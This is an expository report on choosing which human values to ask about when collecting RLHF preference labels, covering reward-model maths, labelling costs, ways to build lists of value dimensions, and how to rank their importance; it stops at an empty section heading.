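# Choosing which human values to ask about: dynamic sampling of preference dimensions in feedback collection for AI alignment

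## What the proposal is and why preference collection gets expensive

Dynamic sampling of preference dimensions is a proposed way to decide which human values to ask people about when collecting their judgments to train an AI model. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes it for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use RLHF to shape language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nobody has written a rule for tact, or for the right amount of caution, that a computer could check, but most people can look at two answers and say which is better. RLHF turns many of these choices into a training signal.

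### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then collect preference comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt with two candidate answers and picks the better one. Each recorded pick is called a label. Developers use these labels to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer to a given prompt and returns that prediction as a single number. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is only an approximation and optimising hard against it produces answers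 that score well without being good.

In that last stage the reward model takes the place of people, so errors in the labels, or judgments that people have since abandoned, can affect how the language model behaves.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $r(A)$ is the reward of answer A, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

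Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A pulls ahead. To see where values come in, write the reward as a weighted sum over preference dimensions, the separate respects in which people judge answers (honesty, brevity, respect for authority and so on):

$$r(A) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, f_k(A).$$

Here $f_k(A)$ is how well answer A does on dimension $k$, and the weight $w_k$ is how much that dimension matters to the person judging.

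In one item that Yeh and colleagues discuss, a user wants a program that reads e-books aloud. In answer A, the assistant asks about budget and file format before recommending anything; in answer B, it names a program straight away. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that A scores 4 on precision and 1 on directness, while B scores 2 and 4. Ana weights precision at 0.8 and directness at 0.2. For her the reward difference is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0, so she picks A with probability 0.73. Ben's weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so his difference is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.5, and he picks A with probability 0.18. They agree on how each answer scores but choose differently because their weights differ.

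If Ana's weights shift to 0.5 and 0.5 over a couple of years, her difference becomes −0.5 and her probability of choosing A falls to 0.38. A reward model trained on her old labels still predicts 0.73. In this report, "drift" means a lasting change of this kind in a weight.

Liu and colleagues show that, given the scores, the weights can be estimated by ordinary logistic regression on the score differences. Any scheme that chooses what to ask has to take into account that a comparison carries information about a weight only if the two answers differ on that dimension. If A and B are equally polite, Ana's choice doesn't show how much she cares about politeness. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, prove the general result that comparisons give no direct evidence about combinations of weights on which the answers never differed. Such a scheme also can't rely on a standard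 reward model for named dimensions, because it has none. The model's features are internal coordinates of a language model (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B), and nobody can identify the one for honesty, so tracking honesty requires adding a named dimension for it.

### The proposal

Yeh and colleagues argue that preferences and ethical standards evolve, while ordinary data collection captures "only a static snapshot of human intent". They give the example of inclusivity, notions of which shift with culture, law and ethical argument, so a model trained on feedback from several years ago may fall short of today's standards. They expect the worst consequences in health care, justice and safety. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a more technical reason for the same concern. Reinforcement learning developed around fixed rewards, where the same action in the same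 situation always earns the same reward, but human preferences are not fixed in this way.

Yeh and colleagues recommend gathering preferences at regular intervals. Asking about everything each time would be a burden, so they add, in part of one sentence, the core of the idea, which is that collection should use dynamic sampling and focus on "the most significant or rapidly changing values".

Yeh and colleagues suggest that developers first find out which values have tended to fluctuate and why, using long-running opinion surveys, trend analysis of news articles and sentiment analysis of social media. ValueCompass, an existing list of fundamental human values, could supply the candidates to track. Developers could also put a fixed set of prompts to people at intervals, much like the recurring evaluation campaigns TREC (for search engines) and SemEval (for language analysis), and ask sooner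 during periods of rapid social change. Yeh and colleagues distinguish changing values from questions whose correct answer depends on the date, which are common in politics, law and technology.

The paper presents no algorithm or experiment. It does not define "significant" or give a rule for weighing significance against speed of change. People's tolerance for emoji might change much faster than their view of medical confidentiality, yet matter far less. The scheme also has a circularity problem, because finding out which values are changing fastest seems to require measuring all of them, which is the expense it is supposed to avoid. The historical and social-media evidence is presumably meant to solve this, since it is cheap per value. But it records what people say about society, which may be a poor guide to how they would judge an AI's answers.

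### What one overall label hides

A small study in the same paper bears on whether a developer could skip the separate dimensions and simply collect new overall labels each year. Yeh and colleagues drew 160 items at random from Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, with half from each part. Three members of their own laboratory relabelled the items and wrote down their reasons. For each item, they could name a winner or answer "both are good" or "both are bad".

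The majority preferred the originally rejected answer in 25% of cases and called both answers bad in another 25%. Agreement among the three was moderate (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The authors then sorted the items with low agreement by the source of the trouble:

| Source of unreliability | Share of low-agreement items |
|---|---|
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 37% |
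| Different preference criteria | 29% |
| Highly subjective question, or missing context | 28% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both answers | 4% |
| Plain labelling mistakes | 2% |

Plain mistakes account for few of the disagreements. "Different criteria" covers cases like the e-book question, where one person wants precision and another wants speed, and cases where one prefers a formal tone and another a casual one. "Different thresholds" covers people who agree on what is wrong with an answer but disagree on how bad it is. For example, when a user new in town asks how to meet people and both answers are nearly useless, a demanding annotator rejects the pair, while a lenient one finds the first answer slightly better.

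An overall label records only which answer won, and none of this. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the annotator prefers the winner, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce even an eight-point scale to a winner and a loser before training. Pooling equal numbers of labels from Ana and Ben gives a fitted probability of 0.46 for answer A, which is nearly even, although neither of them is close to indifferent. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example, in which users split 51% to 49% and always serving the majority answer disappoints the other 49%. If next year's pooled figure rose from 0.46 to 0.55, a developer could not tell whether Ana had changed her mind, Ben had changed his, or the new annotators included more people with Ana's preferences.

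Thresholds add another difficulty. In the weighted sum, a stricter view of what counts as rude changes the score $f_k$ that a person would assign, or adds a cut-off to the formula, but doesn't change the weight on politeness. A scheme that tracks only weights could wrongly record stricter standards as a change in priorities.

The study is weak evidence for quantitative claims. It has only 160 items, so the largest category in the table must have fewer than 60, and the annotators were specialists who already knew the dataset. It also compares different people at a single time, so it provides no evidence that anyone's values drift. It is reasonable evidence, though, that much of the disagreement usually treated as noise has structure, and that capturing that structure requires asking about each dimension separately.

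### What the labels cost

That is where the expense comes from, because the number of dimensions multiplies everything else. With 50 values, 500 comparisons for each and four rounds a year, the total is

$$50 \times 500 \times 4 = 100{,}000 \text{ labels a year.}$$

None of the three factors is excessive. A share estimated from 500 independent answers has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and the difference between two such rounds has a margin of about 6. Halving those margins takes 2,000 comparisons per value. Reporting separately on five countries or age groups at the same precision takes five times as many comparisons.

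The price of a label varies widely with who supplies it. Lambert puts a piece of human preference data in 2026 at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) derives $1.30 to $1.55 from a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. The lowest estimate, $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models. The highest comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which practising lawyers compared legal documents. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, and the study values the lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour, so a label costs $4 to $32.

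| Who supplies the label | Price of one label | Price of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, general figure for 2026 (Lambert) | $1 to over $10 | $100,000 to over $1 million |
| Crowdworkers (Banerjee and colleagues) | $1.30–$1.55 | $130,000–$155,000 |
| Small trained team with AI tools (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) | $0.10–$0.70 | $10,000–$70,000 |
| Practising lawyers (Yang and colleagues) | $4–$32 | $400,000–$3.2 million |

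The cheapest row is the least applicable to questions about values. The Skywork annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs they could not decide, and questions about values are largely the kind they set aside. Language models also pre-checked many of the pairs, and some of the annotators were authors who worked unpaid.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a simple judgment took just under a minute, so 100,000 of them would take nearly 1,600 hours. Judging long answers to hard questions takes longer. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds for a plain A-or-B choice, so 100,000 choices would take more than 11,600 hours. The Skywork team, with fewer than 20 annotators, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that rate, the year's four rounds would take 33 to 50 weeks.

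A large developer can afford $130,000 a year. Lambert describes a six-week data contract of about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones. The case for selective sampling becomes strong only as the factors grow. Monthly rounds in five countries would need 1.5 million labels, which would cost close to $2 million at $1.30 each, and expert annotators would cost several times more. Smaller organisations reach the limit of what they can afford much earlier.

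The multiplication also overstates how many comparisons are needed, because it assumes that every value needs its own, when one choice can inform several weights at once. Shen and colleagues inferred weights on 29 dimensions of radiology summaries from only 100 comparisons per simulated user. Models built with those weights beat an equal-weights model in 91.7% of decided contests, compared with 64.3% for story writing with 16 dimensions. Beating equal weights is much easier than detecting a shift of a few points in one weight over time, so sharing labels probably reduces the expense without eliminating it.

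Language models can also act as judges, supplying labels in place of people at less than a cent each by Lambert's estimate. These AI judges are good value for ordinary training. Banerjee and colleagues found that AI-labelled data delivered most of its benefit on helpfulness within a few hundred dollars, while human data overtook it only at $13,000, and for just two of the three models they trained. Those comparisons measured general answer quality, as rated by another AI. Tracking drift still requires asking people, because an AI judge learned its values from past data and would mostly give the same answers if asked again next year.

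### The steps of a working scheme

Turning the proposal into something a developer could run takes six steps, in this order.

1. List the dimensions. The list has to be long enough to cover what people care about and short enough to pay for.
2. Score the significance of each dimension, meaning how much harm a wrong weight on it would do to the AI's behaviour.
3. Detect drift. This means separating a lasting change in a weight from response instability, the tendency of people to answer the same question differently on different days.
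4. Divide the budget. An allocation rule turns the significance and drift estimates into a number of labels per dimension, usually with a floor, a minimum that every dimension receives. Suppose each of the 50 values gets 50 labels a round and ten priority values get 500 more. The year's total drops from 100,000 to 30,000, but a value on the floor now has a margin of error of about 14 points, wide enough to hide a real change.
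5. Choose the questions and the people. The two answers in a comparison must differ on the dimension under study, and the annotators must represent those whose values the model is supposed to follow.
6. Update the model with the new labels, which cover some dimensions thickly and others hardly at all, and decide how far to trust the old ones.

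## Drawing up the list of preference dimensions

A dynamic sampling scheme can only select dimensions that are already on its list. To draw up the list, a developer can borrow a ready-made one, let annotators name dimensions as they work, or run an algorithm over existing labels to find what people's choices depend on. What goes on the list has lasting effects, because the scheme cannot detect drift in a value that is missing from it.

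### Ready-made lists

Yeh and colleagues point developers to the list of 56 values in *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), which draws on Schwartz's theory of basic values, a standard account in cross-cultural psychology. The values include honesty, equality, freedom, wealth, politeness, national security and acceptance of one's portion in life. The accompanying survey presents a scenario in which an AI assists someone, for instance with a healthcare decision. Respondents then rate, from −2 to 2, how far they agree that AI assistants should align with each value, or mark the value as irrelevant.

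The survey had 112 respondents across four scenarios in seven countries, or four people per combination, which is far too few for a baseline from which to measure drift. The list doesn't depend on the sample, but the ratings varied by scenario and country, so a single weight for a value such as national security may not mean much. Even without separate weights for each scenario, collecting 500 comparisons for each of the 56 values four times a year would require 112,000 labels a year.

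A bigger difficulty is that Schwartz's values describe what people want from their lives, which is not quite what they want from an answer. Two replies to a question about tax forms are unlikely to differ in "mature love", so comparing them would reveal nothing about how much weight people give it. The list also has no entry for length or formatting, although both strongly affect which answers people pick. Yeh and colleagues suggest using the list to guide prompt writing, which is probably its best use. For each value, a developer would try to write questions whose reasonable answers could differ on that value, and drop the value if nobody can think of any.

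The second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2) has a much shorter list, with six entries: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses them as the dimensions in a simulation of moral change since the sixteenth century. Six dimensions would need only 12,000 labels a year on the same assumptions, but Shen, Knearem and colleagues object that evaluations built on six moral foundations miss honesty and creativity. Honesty is an important value to include when the subject is an AI system.

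Preference datasets have their own lists, which stay closer to what annotators see on the screen. Anthropic-HH has two dimensions, helpfulness and harmlessness. UltraFeedback, a large dataset with ratings by an AI judge, has four: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In *Hummer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used UltraFeedback to build a new list. They had GPT-4 pick the better answer in each of 400 randomly sampled pairs and name the dimension that decided the choice. GPT-4 then merged the resulting 37 dimensions into six: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity.

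Hummer is early work on conflict between dimensions, a problem that any selective scheme will run into. Wu and colleagues train a reward model on all $n$ dimensions and record its accuracy $u_s$ on each dimension $s$. They then make $n$ copies and train each copy further on one dimension $i$ alone, which gives new accuracies $\bar u_{i,s}$. Their measure, Alignment Dimension Conflict, averages the squared losses on the other dimensions:

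$$\text{ADC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s\neq i}\big(\min\{\bar u_{i,s}-u_s,\,0\}\big)^2 .$$

Suppose there are three dimensions, and extra training on conciseness lowers accuracy on depth by 4 points and raises it on tone by 2. Gains count as zero, so conciseness contributes 4² / 2 = 8 to the average. Dynamic sampling deliberately creates a similar imbalance by giving the reward model more labels on a few dimensions than on the rest. If a developer's list scores high on this measure, accuracy will probably fall on the dimensions that receive few new labels, even if nobody's values have changed.

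Wu and colleagues chose their six dimensions to keep such conflict low. This is convenient for training but a poor way to choose a list of values. People have to trade privacy against public safety, for example, and a developer who merges or drops entries until the conflict disappears removes the trade-offs most worth asking about.

### Letting annotators name the dimensions

A ready-made list of dimensions is a guess about what annotators will care about. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked the annotators instead. In their toast task, a robot moves a slice of toast from a tray to a plate, ideally with a spatula. An annotator names the dimensions that seem relevant, watches two recordings side by side, and marks which is better on each dimension or that they are equal. In one recording, the robot may grab the toast with its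 gripper, which is unhygienic, while in the other it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Annotators who can only say which recording is better overall have to weigh hygiene against dropping the toast, and different annotators will weigh them differently.

A single reward model scores all the dimensions. It takes the recording and a question that names the dimension, such as "What is the score for speed?", and returns a number. Because Torne and colleagues built it on a pretrained vision-language model, it can treat "speed", "fast" and "efficient" as similar in meaning, so nobody has to standardise the vocabulary before training.

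For the toast task, annotators gave 295 pairs of recordings about 1,480 labels, or about five per pair, using 41 distinct label names. They produced each label about 1.85 times faster than a single overall label, because they could make several judgments from one viewing. Five labels still take about 2.7 times as long as one overall label, so developers save time only if they want all five. The five labels are also less informative than five independent judgments, because they come from one person looking at one pair, and a general liking for one recording can influence all five.

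The extra detail helped training. Across four real-world tasks, robots trained this way succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 34% for robots trained on single overall preferences, even though Torne and colleagues collected extra overall labels to close most or all of the gap in label count. The figures for individual tasks are rough because each method had 20 trials per task, but the difference is large.

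The result most relevant to tracking values comes from a task in which the robot folds a pair of shorts. In early rounds, annotators mostly labeled whether each fold happened at all. Once the robot could fold reliably, they labeled wrinkles and the alignment of the finished garment instead. Torne and colleagues present this as annotators rewriting their criteria as they go, but their appendix is inconsistent. It lists shorts folding among the tasks with predefined dimensions, and elsewhere describes the annotators as writing their own. If the dimensions were predefined, the annotators only shifted their attention among ten existing dimensions.

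Either way, people still cared whether the robot folded the shorts, so the shift was not drift in their values. Folding stopped deciding comparisons because the recordings no longer differed on it. The same could happen with a chatbot. If a new model almost never insults its users, annotators will stop mentioning insults, and a scheme that weights each value by how often annotators name it would wrongly record courtesy as less important than before.

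Free naming also makes rounds hard to compare. If annotators write "careful" this year and "gentle" next year, someone has to decide whether these are one dimension or two. Torne and colleagues faced a similar problem when they trained the robot, which needed a fixed set of dimensions. They used five for the toast task. Free naming therefore works well for finding candidate dimensions but poorly for tracking them across rounds.

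### Extracting dimensions from labels

Low-rank reward models infer preference dimensions from people's choices, an approach that comes from recommender systems. Unlike ready-made and free-form lists, they don't assume that people can say what they care about. If many people have judged overlapping sets of answers, a small number of shared axes may account for most of the differences between their judgments, and the model then needs only one weight per axis for each person. Each axis serves as a preference dimension, but an algorithm found it and nobody has named it yet.

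Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, proceed as follows.

1. Arrange the labels in a table with one row per person and one column per pair of answers. A cell holds 1 if that person preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second. Many cells may be empty.
2. Assume that behind each cell lies a probability $\sigma(\lambda_i^{\top}\phi_m)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the list of person $i$'s weights and $\phi_m$ records how far the two answers in pair $m$ differ on each axis. This is the weighted sum from the previous section, but now the weights and the scores are both unknown.
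3. Get a first guess at both with singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a large table as the product of two thin ones. Starting from random numbers instead made the results vary much more from run to run.
4. Adjust both until the observed choices are as probable as possible. A neural network learns to produce the scores from the text, so that it can also score answers nobody has judged, and a penalty on large weights keeps the fit stable.
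5. For a new person, hold the axes fixed and estimate only the weights. This is ordinary logistic regression and needs few answers.

When a language model played the user, personalised answers beat the unpersonalised model's 77% of the time after five comparisons, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty, so about ten comparisons are enough to learn a simulated user's weights. In a smaller test with 28 human volunteers, Shenfeld and colleagues learned each person's weights from 15 comparisons, and the personalised answers beat GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%).

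*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same model and tests it on more data from real people. One test used PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Given about four comparisons from each of 643 people who were not in the training data, LoRe predicted 71% of their further choices correctly, against 61% for a single reward model shared by everyone. On summaries of Reddit posts the advantage was much smaller (66.7% against 64.3% with the larger training set), perhaps because people disagree less about what makes a good summary.

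These results concern prediction, but a scheme for tracking values also needs meaningful axes. The factorization doesn't guarantee them, as the e-book example with Ana and Ben can show. Answer A leads answer B by 2 on precision and trails it by 3 on directness. Ana's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and Ben's are 0.3 and 0.7. We can replace the two dimensions with their sum and their difference, so that A trails by 1 on the sum and leads by 5 on the difference. Ana's weights on the new axes are then 0.5 and 0.3, and Ben's are 0.5 and −0.2.

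| | Precision and directness | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0 | −0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.0 |
| Ben | 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.5 | −0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −1.5 |

Every prediction is the same, for this pair and for any other, so no number of comparisons can show which description is right. In general, for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$\lambda^{\top}\phi = (\lambda^{\top}R^{-1})(R\,\phi),$$

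and the algorithm may settle on any of these versions. "Precision minus directness" still has a recognisable meaning. A mixture of six dimensions in odd proportions usually has none. Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be non-negative and to add up to one, which narrows the choice of axes but doesn't generally settle it.

This is a serious problem for dynamic sampling, because which values seem to be changing fastest depends on which of several equivalent sets of axes the algorithm happened to find. When Ana's weights drift from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, her weights on precision and directness both change by 0.3. On the other pair of axes, her weight on the sum stays at 0.5 and only her weight on the difference changes. Learned axes can show that something has changed, but someone has to fix the axes and name them to tell what it was.

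Shenfeld and colleagues name each axis afterwards by collecting its highest- and lowest-scoring answers and having GPT-4 describe the contrast, which gives names such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". Convincing names were easy to get in this test, because the team had built its simulated users from seven attributes of this kind. The method also needs many people to judge the same pairs, which existing datasets rarely provide. PRISM doesn't, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to fill in the missing judgments with labels from language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also criticizes these methods for representing a person's weights as a single point, with no margin of error. Without one, a developer cannot tell a real change in the weights from a poor estimate.

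Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, aim for readable dimensions from the start. For each pair of answers, they convert both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild its input from a few active features, then breaks the difference into 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model reads five pairs on which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". A second language model applies the description to 300 fresh pairs, and the researchers discard the description if the results don't track the feature's strength in those pairs. Finally, a regression that controls for length estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred.

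Here are some of their estimates for LMArena, a website where the public votes on chatbot answers, and for Community Alignment, a dataset built around differences in values.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps rather than advice on mindset | +17 points |
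| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Across datasets, the features achieve about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so the list misses about a third of what a reward model can predict. The features also agree reasonably well with the reasons annotators wrote down. At least one active feature matched the stated reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, found that five to ten plain-language concepts accounted for much of the signal.

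The sustainability figure shows why such estimates should not be treated as weights on values. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the Community Alignment annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability was irrelevant to those conversations, so the estimate mostly measures annotators' irritation at irrelevant content. The sign of an estimate can also change with context. Reddit users reward jokes and informality, while annotators for PRISM and Anthropic-HH penalise them. Finally, a feature can be readable without being a preference. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), a reward model with 20 specialised parts yields descriptions such as "asks for advice, feedback, or discussion" on a personal or professional challenge, which is a kind of request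 and not something people value in an answer.

The answers in the dataset also limit what extraction can find. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, and its features mostly concern tone, style and whether the model engages with the topic. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four deliberately diverse answers to each prompt, and the features concern content, such as optimism versus criticism. If no pair contrasts a traditional answer with a secular one, no algorithm will find that dimension. Finding the features requires the answers but no labels, so a developer can check what a batch of comparisons can measure before paying anyone to judge it.

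### Overlap and granularity

However a developer gets the list, its length is partly a matter of choice.

| Source | Number of dimensions |
|---|---|
| ValueCompass | 56 |
| MFQ-2 | 6 |
| Wu and colleagues | 37 from GPT-4, 6 after merging |
| Torne and colleagues, toast task | 41 from annotators, 5 for training the robot |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Little gain beyond about 6 |
| Movva and colleagues | 32 per dataset, about 4 active per pair |

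The reasons for stopping at about six dimensions differ from row to row, so the similar counts don't show that six is the natural number. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, had 40 answers per person in that test, and with so few answers additional axes are hard to estimate even if they exist.

Long lists tend to overlap. ValueCompass has both equality and social justice, and both pleasure and enjoying life. When two dimensions rise and fall together across the answers, comparisons reveal how much people care about the two combined and very little about how that concern divides between them. If the score differences on two dimensions have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of

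$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

This is exact for linear regression and a reasonable approximation for logistic regression. At a correlation of 0.5, the same precision takes a third more labels, and at 0.9 it takes more than five times as many. Overlap can also mislead the selection of dimensions. A real change in how people weigh equality may also show up under social justice, and a rule that favors dimensions whose weights are changing would then request extra labels for both.

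Merging entries saves those labels but can hide changes in people's values. The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire had a single foundation for fairness, which the MFQ-2 splits into equality and proportionality. In the weights Freedman made up for her simulation, the largest sixteenth-century group has −1.0 for equality and 0.8 for proportionality, while the largest twenty-first-century group has 1.2 and 0.2. A single fairness dimension that averaged the two would rise from −0.1 to 0.7, hiding the fall in proportionality. With slightly different numbers, the two changes would cancel out, and a scheme that focuses on changing dimensions would stop asking about fairness.

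It makes sense to split a dimension if people already disagree about its parts. Movva and colleagues found that most Community Alignment annotators prefer lists to paragraphs, but estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. A broad dimension called "good formatting" would group these people together and make it hard to see a change in the size of the minority. If two entries almost never differ, either in the answers or in people's opinions of them, one entry is enough.

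### Values missing from the list

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about the harm of leaving something a person values out of an AI system's objective altogether. In the paper's model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so at the limit of what is feasible, more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives an AI system a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the system keeps increasing that proxy for as long as it can.

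If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Suppose some omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the process had not settled. This happens even though the proxy does not penalize the omitted attribute, because lowering that attribute frees resources.

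Leaving an omitted attribute at its minimum might be tolerable if the gains elsewhere were large enough. The main theorem shows that they never are if, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. This condition rules out worlds where an enormous amount of one good thing can make up for the loss of another. When it holds, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary for a guarantee this general.

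Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that ranks content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose, for simplicity, that no attribute can fall below zero and that the site starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement raises utility at first, to as much as 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But revenue and engagement can still increase, so the system continues until they reach 7.1 each, diversity and well-being reach zero, and utility falls to 14.1. In the paper's own version, the site ends up worse off than it began whichever two attributes the designer picks.

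It is debatable how far this applies to language models. Depth and conciseness compete for space in an answer, but honesty and politeness often don't. The theorem also assumes that optimisation runs to the end, whereas RLHF includes a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the theorem among works on limiting optimisation as a safeguard. However, it is hard to know when to stop, since in the website example the proxy was still rising when the site passed its best state.

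Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person who regularly updates the proxy objective to reflect the current state of the world can gain from the system, even under adversarial assumptions. This is encouraging for a scheme that renews its labels regularly, but the person in their model can see which attributes have fallen. A developer who asks only about the dimensions on a list cannot see a fall in one that is missing from it, and so needs a way to add dimensions. Each round could include some comparisons in which annotators name their own dimensions, and the developer could rerun an extraction like that of Movva and colleagues on the new labels. If the listed dimensions predict people's overall choices less well than they did a year earlier, the list is probably missing something.

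Omitting a dimension from the list does much more harm than listing it but asking no questions about it this round, because a listed dimension keeps its last weight. Suppose the website's designers list all four attributes but hold outdated weights of 0.5 for diversity and well-being, whose true weights are now 1. Full optimisation then gives 6.3 each for revenue and engagement and 3.2 each for diversity and well-being, for a utility of 19.0, which is 1 point below the maximum of 20. Leaving the two attributes out lowers utility by nearly 6 points.

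That protection holds only while the old weight is roughly right. If hardly anyone cared about a value when the developer last asked, its weight is near zero, and the system will treat it much like a missing value until somebody asks again. This is one argument for a floor. Refitting weights over fixed axes, as Freedman does, cannot help with a value that has no axis, however many people have come to care about it.

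## Judging which dimensions matter most

Yeh and colleagues don't explain how to recognise a significant value. No dataset records how much harm a wrong weight would do, so researchers need a measurable proxy. They could use how large a dimension's weight is, how uncertain that weight is, how much the dimension affects the AI's choices, how severe the harm would be if the weight were wrong, or how much people or groups disagree about it. These proxies can put the same dimensions in quite different orders.

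### Size of the weight

The simplest rule ranks dimensions by the absolute size of their weights, which can be estimated from any scored preference dataset. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fits a linear model to 50 automatically discovered features and uses the coefficients to measure their importance. The largest coefficient is for "includes educational content" (0.283) in Anthropic-HH and for "conveys surprise or unexpectedness" (0.217) in SHP, a dataset built from Reddit. The ranking therefore varies with the dataset, as do the estimates of Movva and colleagues.

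It also depends on units. If scores for accuracy run from 0 to 10 and scores for tact from 0 to 1, equal weights give accuracy ten times the influence. A fairer measure multiplies the weight by how much answers typically differ on the dimension:

$$|w_k| \times \mathrm{SD}(\text{difference in } f_k \text{ between two answers}).$$

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that a similar problem arises even when all the scores nominally share a scale. They study rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. The gap $g_k$ is the judge's average score on criterion $k$ for answers that meet it minus the average for answers that don't. A criterion with an assigned weight of $w_k$ enters the total reward with a weight of $w_k g_k$. If the gap is large for spelling but small for tact, spelling counts for more, even if the developer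 weighted the two equally. Equalising the gaps doesn't reliably fix this. In one test it cut the share of answer groups that the rewards ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in a criterion's scores.

A developer can also ask directly which dimensions matter most. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has a language model compare criteria two at a time, because models are unreliable at distributing weights over a whole list.

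1. For each pair of criteria, the model picks the more important one for the prompt. It does so twice, with the order reversed, and the pick counts only if both answers agree.
2. The picks go into a square table. A cell holds a fixed ratio, say 3, if the row's criterion won, 1/3 if it lost, and 1 if neither won.
3. The weights are the table's principal eigenvector. When the picks are perfectly consistent, the ratio of any two weights equals the number in the corresponding cell.
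4. If the picks contradict each other too much (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), the model goes through all the pairs again.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, a rubric for the question "What is the capital of France?" has three criteria: a correct answer, a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores 2/3, while a bare "Paris" scores 1/3. If correctness is judged more important than each of the other two criteria, and those two tie, the weights become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and "Paris" wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The same procedure could work with people, but the 56 values in ValueCompass form 1,540 pairs, and what people call important may differ from what decides their choices.

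A single weight can also mislead when extra points on a dimension don't all matter equally. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that treating nonlinear preferences as linear can distort comparisons of how important the criteria are. For example, accuracy in medical advice may matter a great deal until the advice is safe and very little after that, but a single weight averages over both ranges.

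The main objection to ranking dimensions by weight is that a large weight may already be well known. Almost everyone wants accurate answers, for example, and another 500 labels would mostly confirm that.

### Uncertainty about the weight

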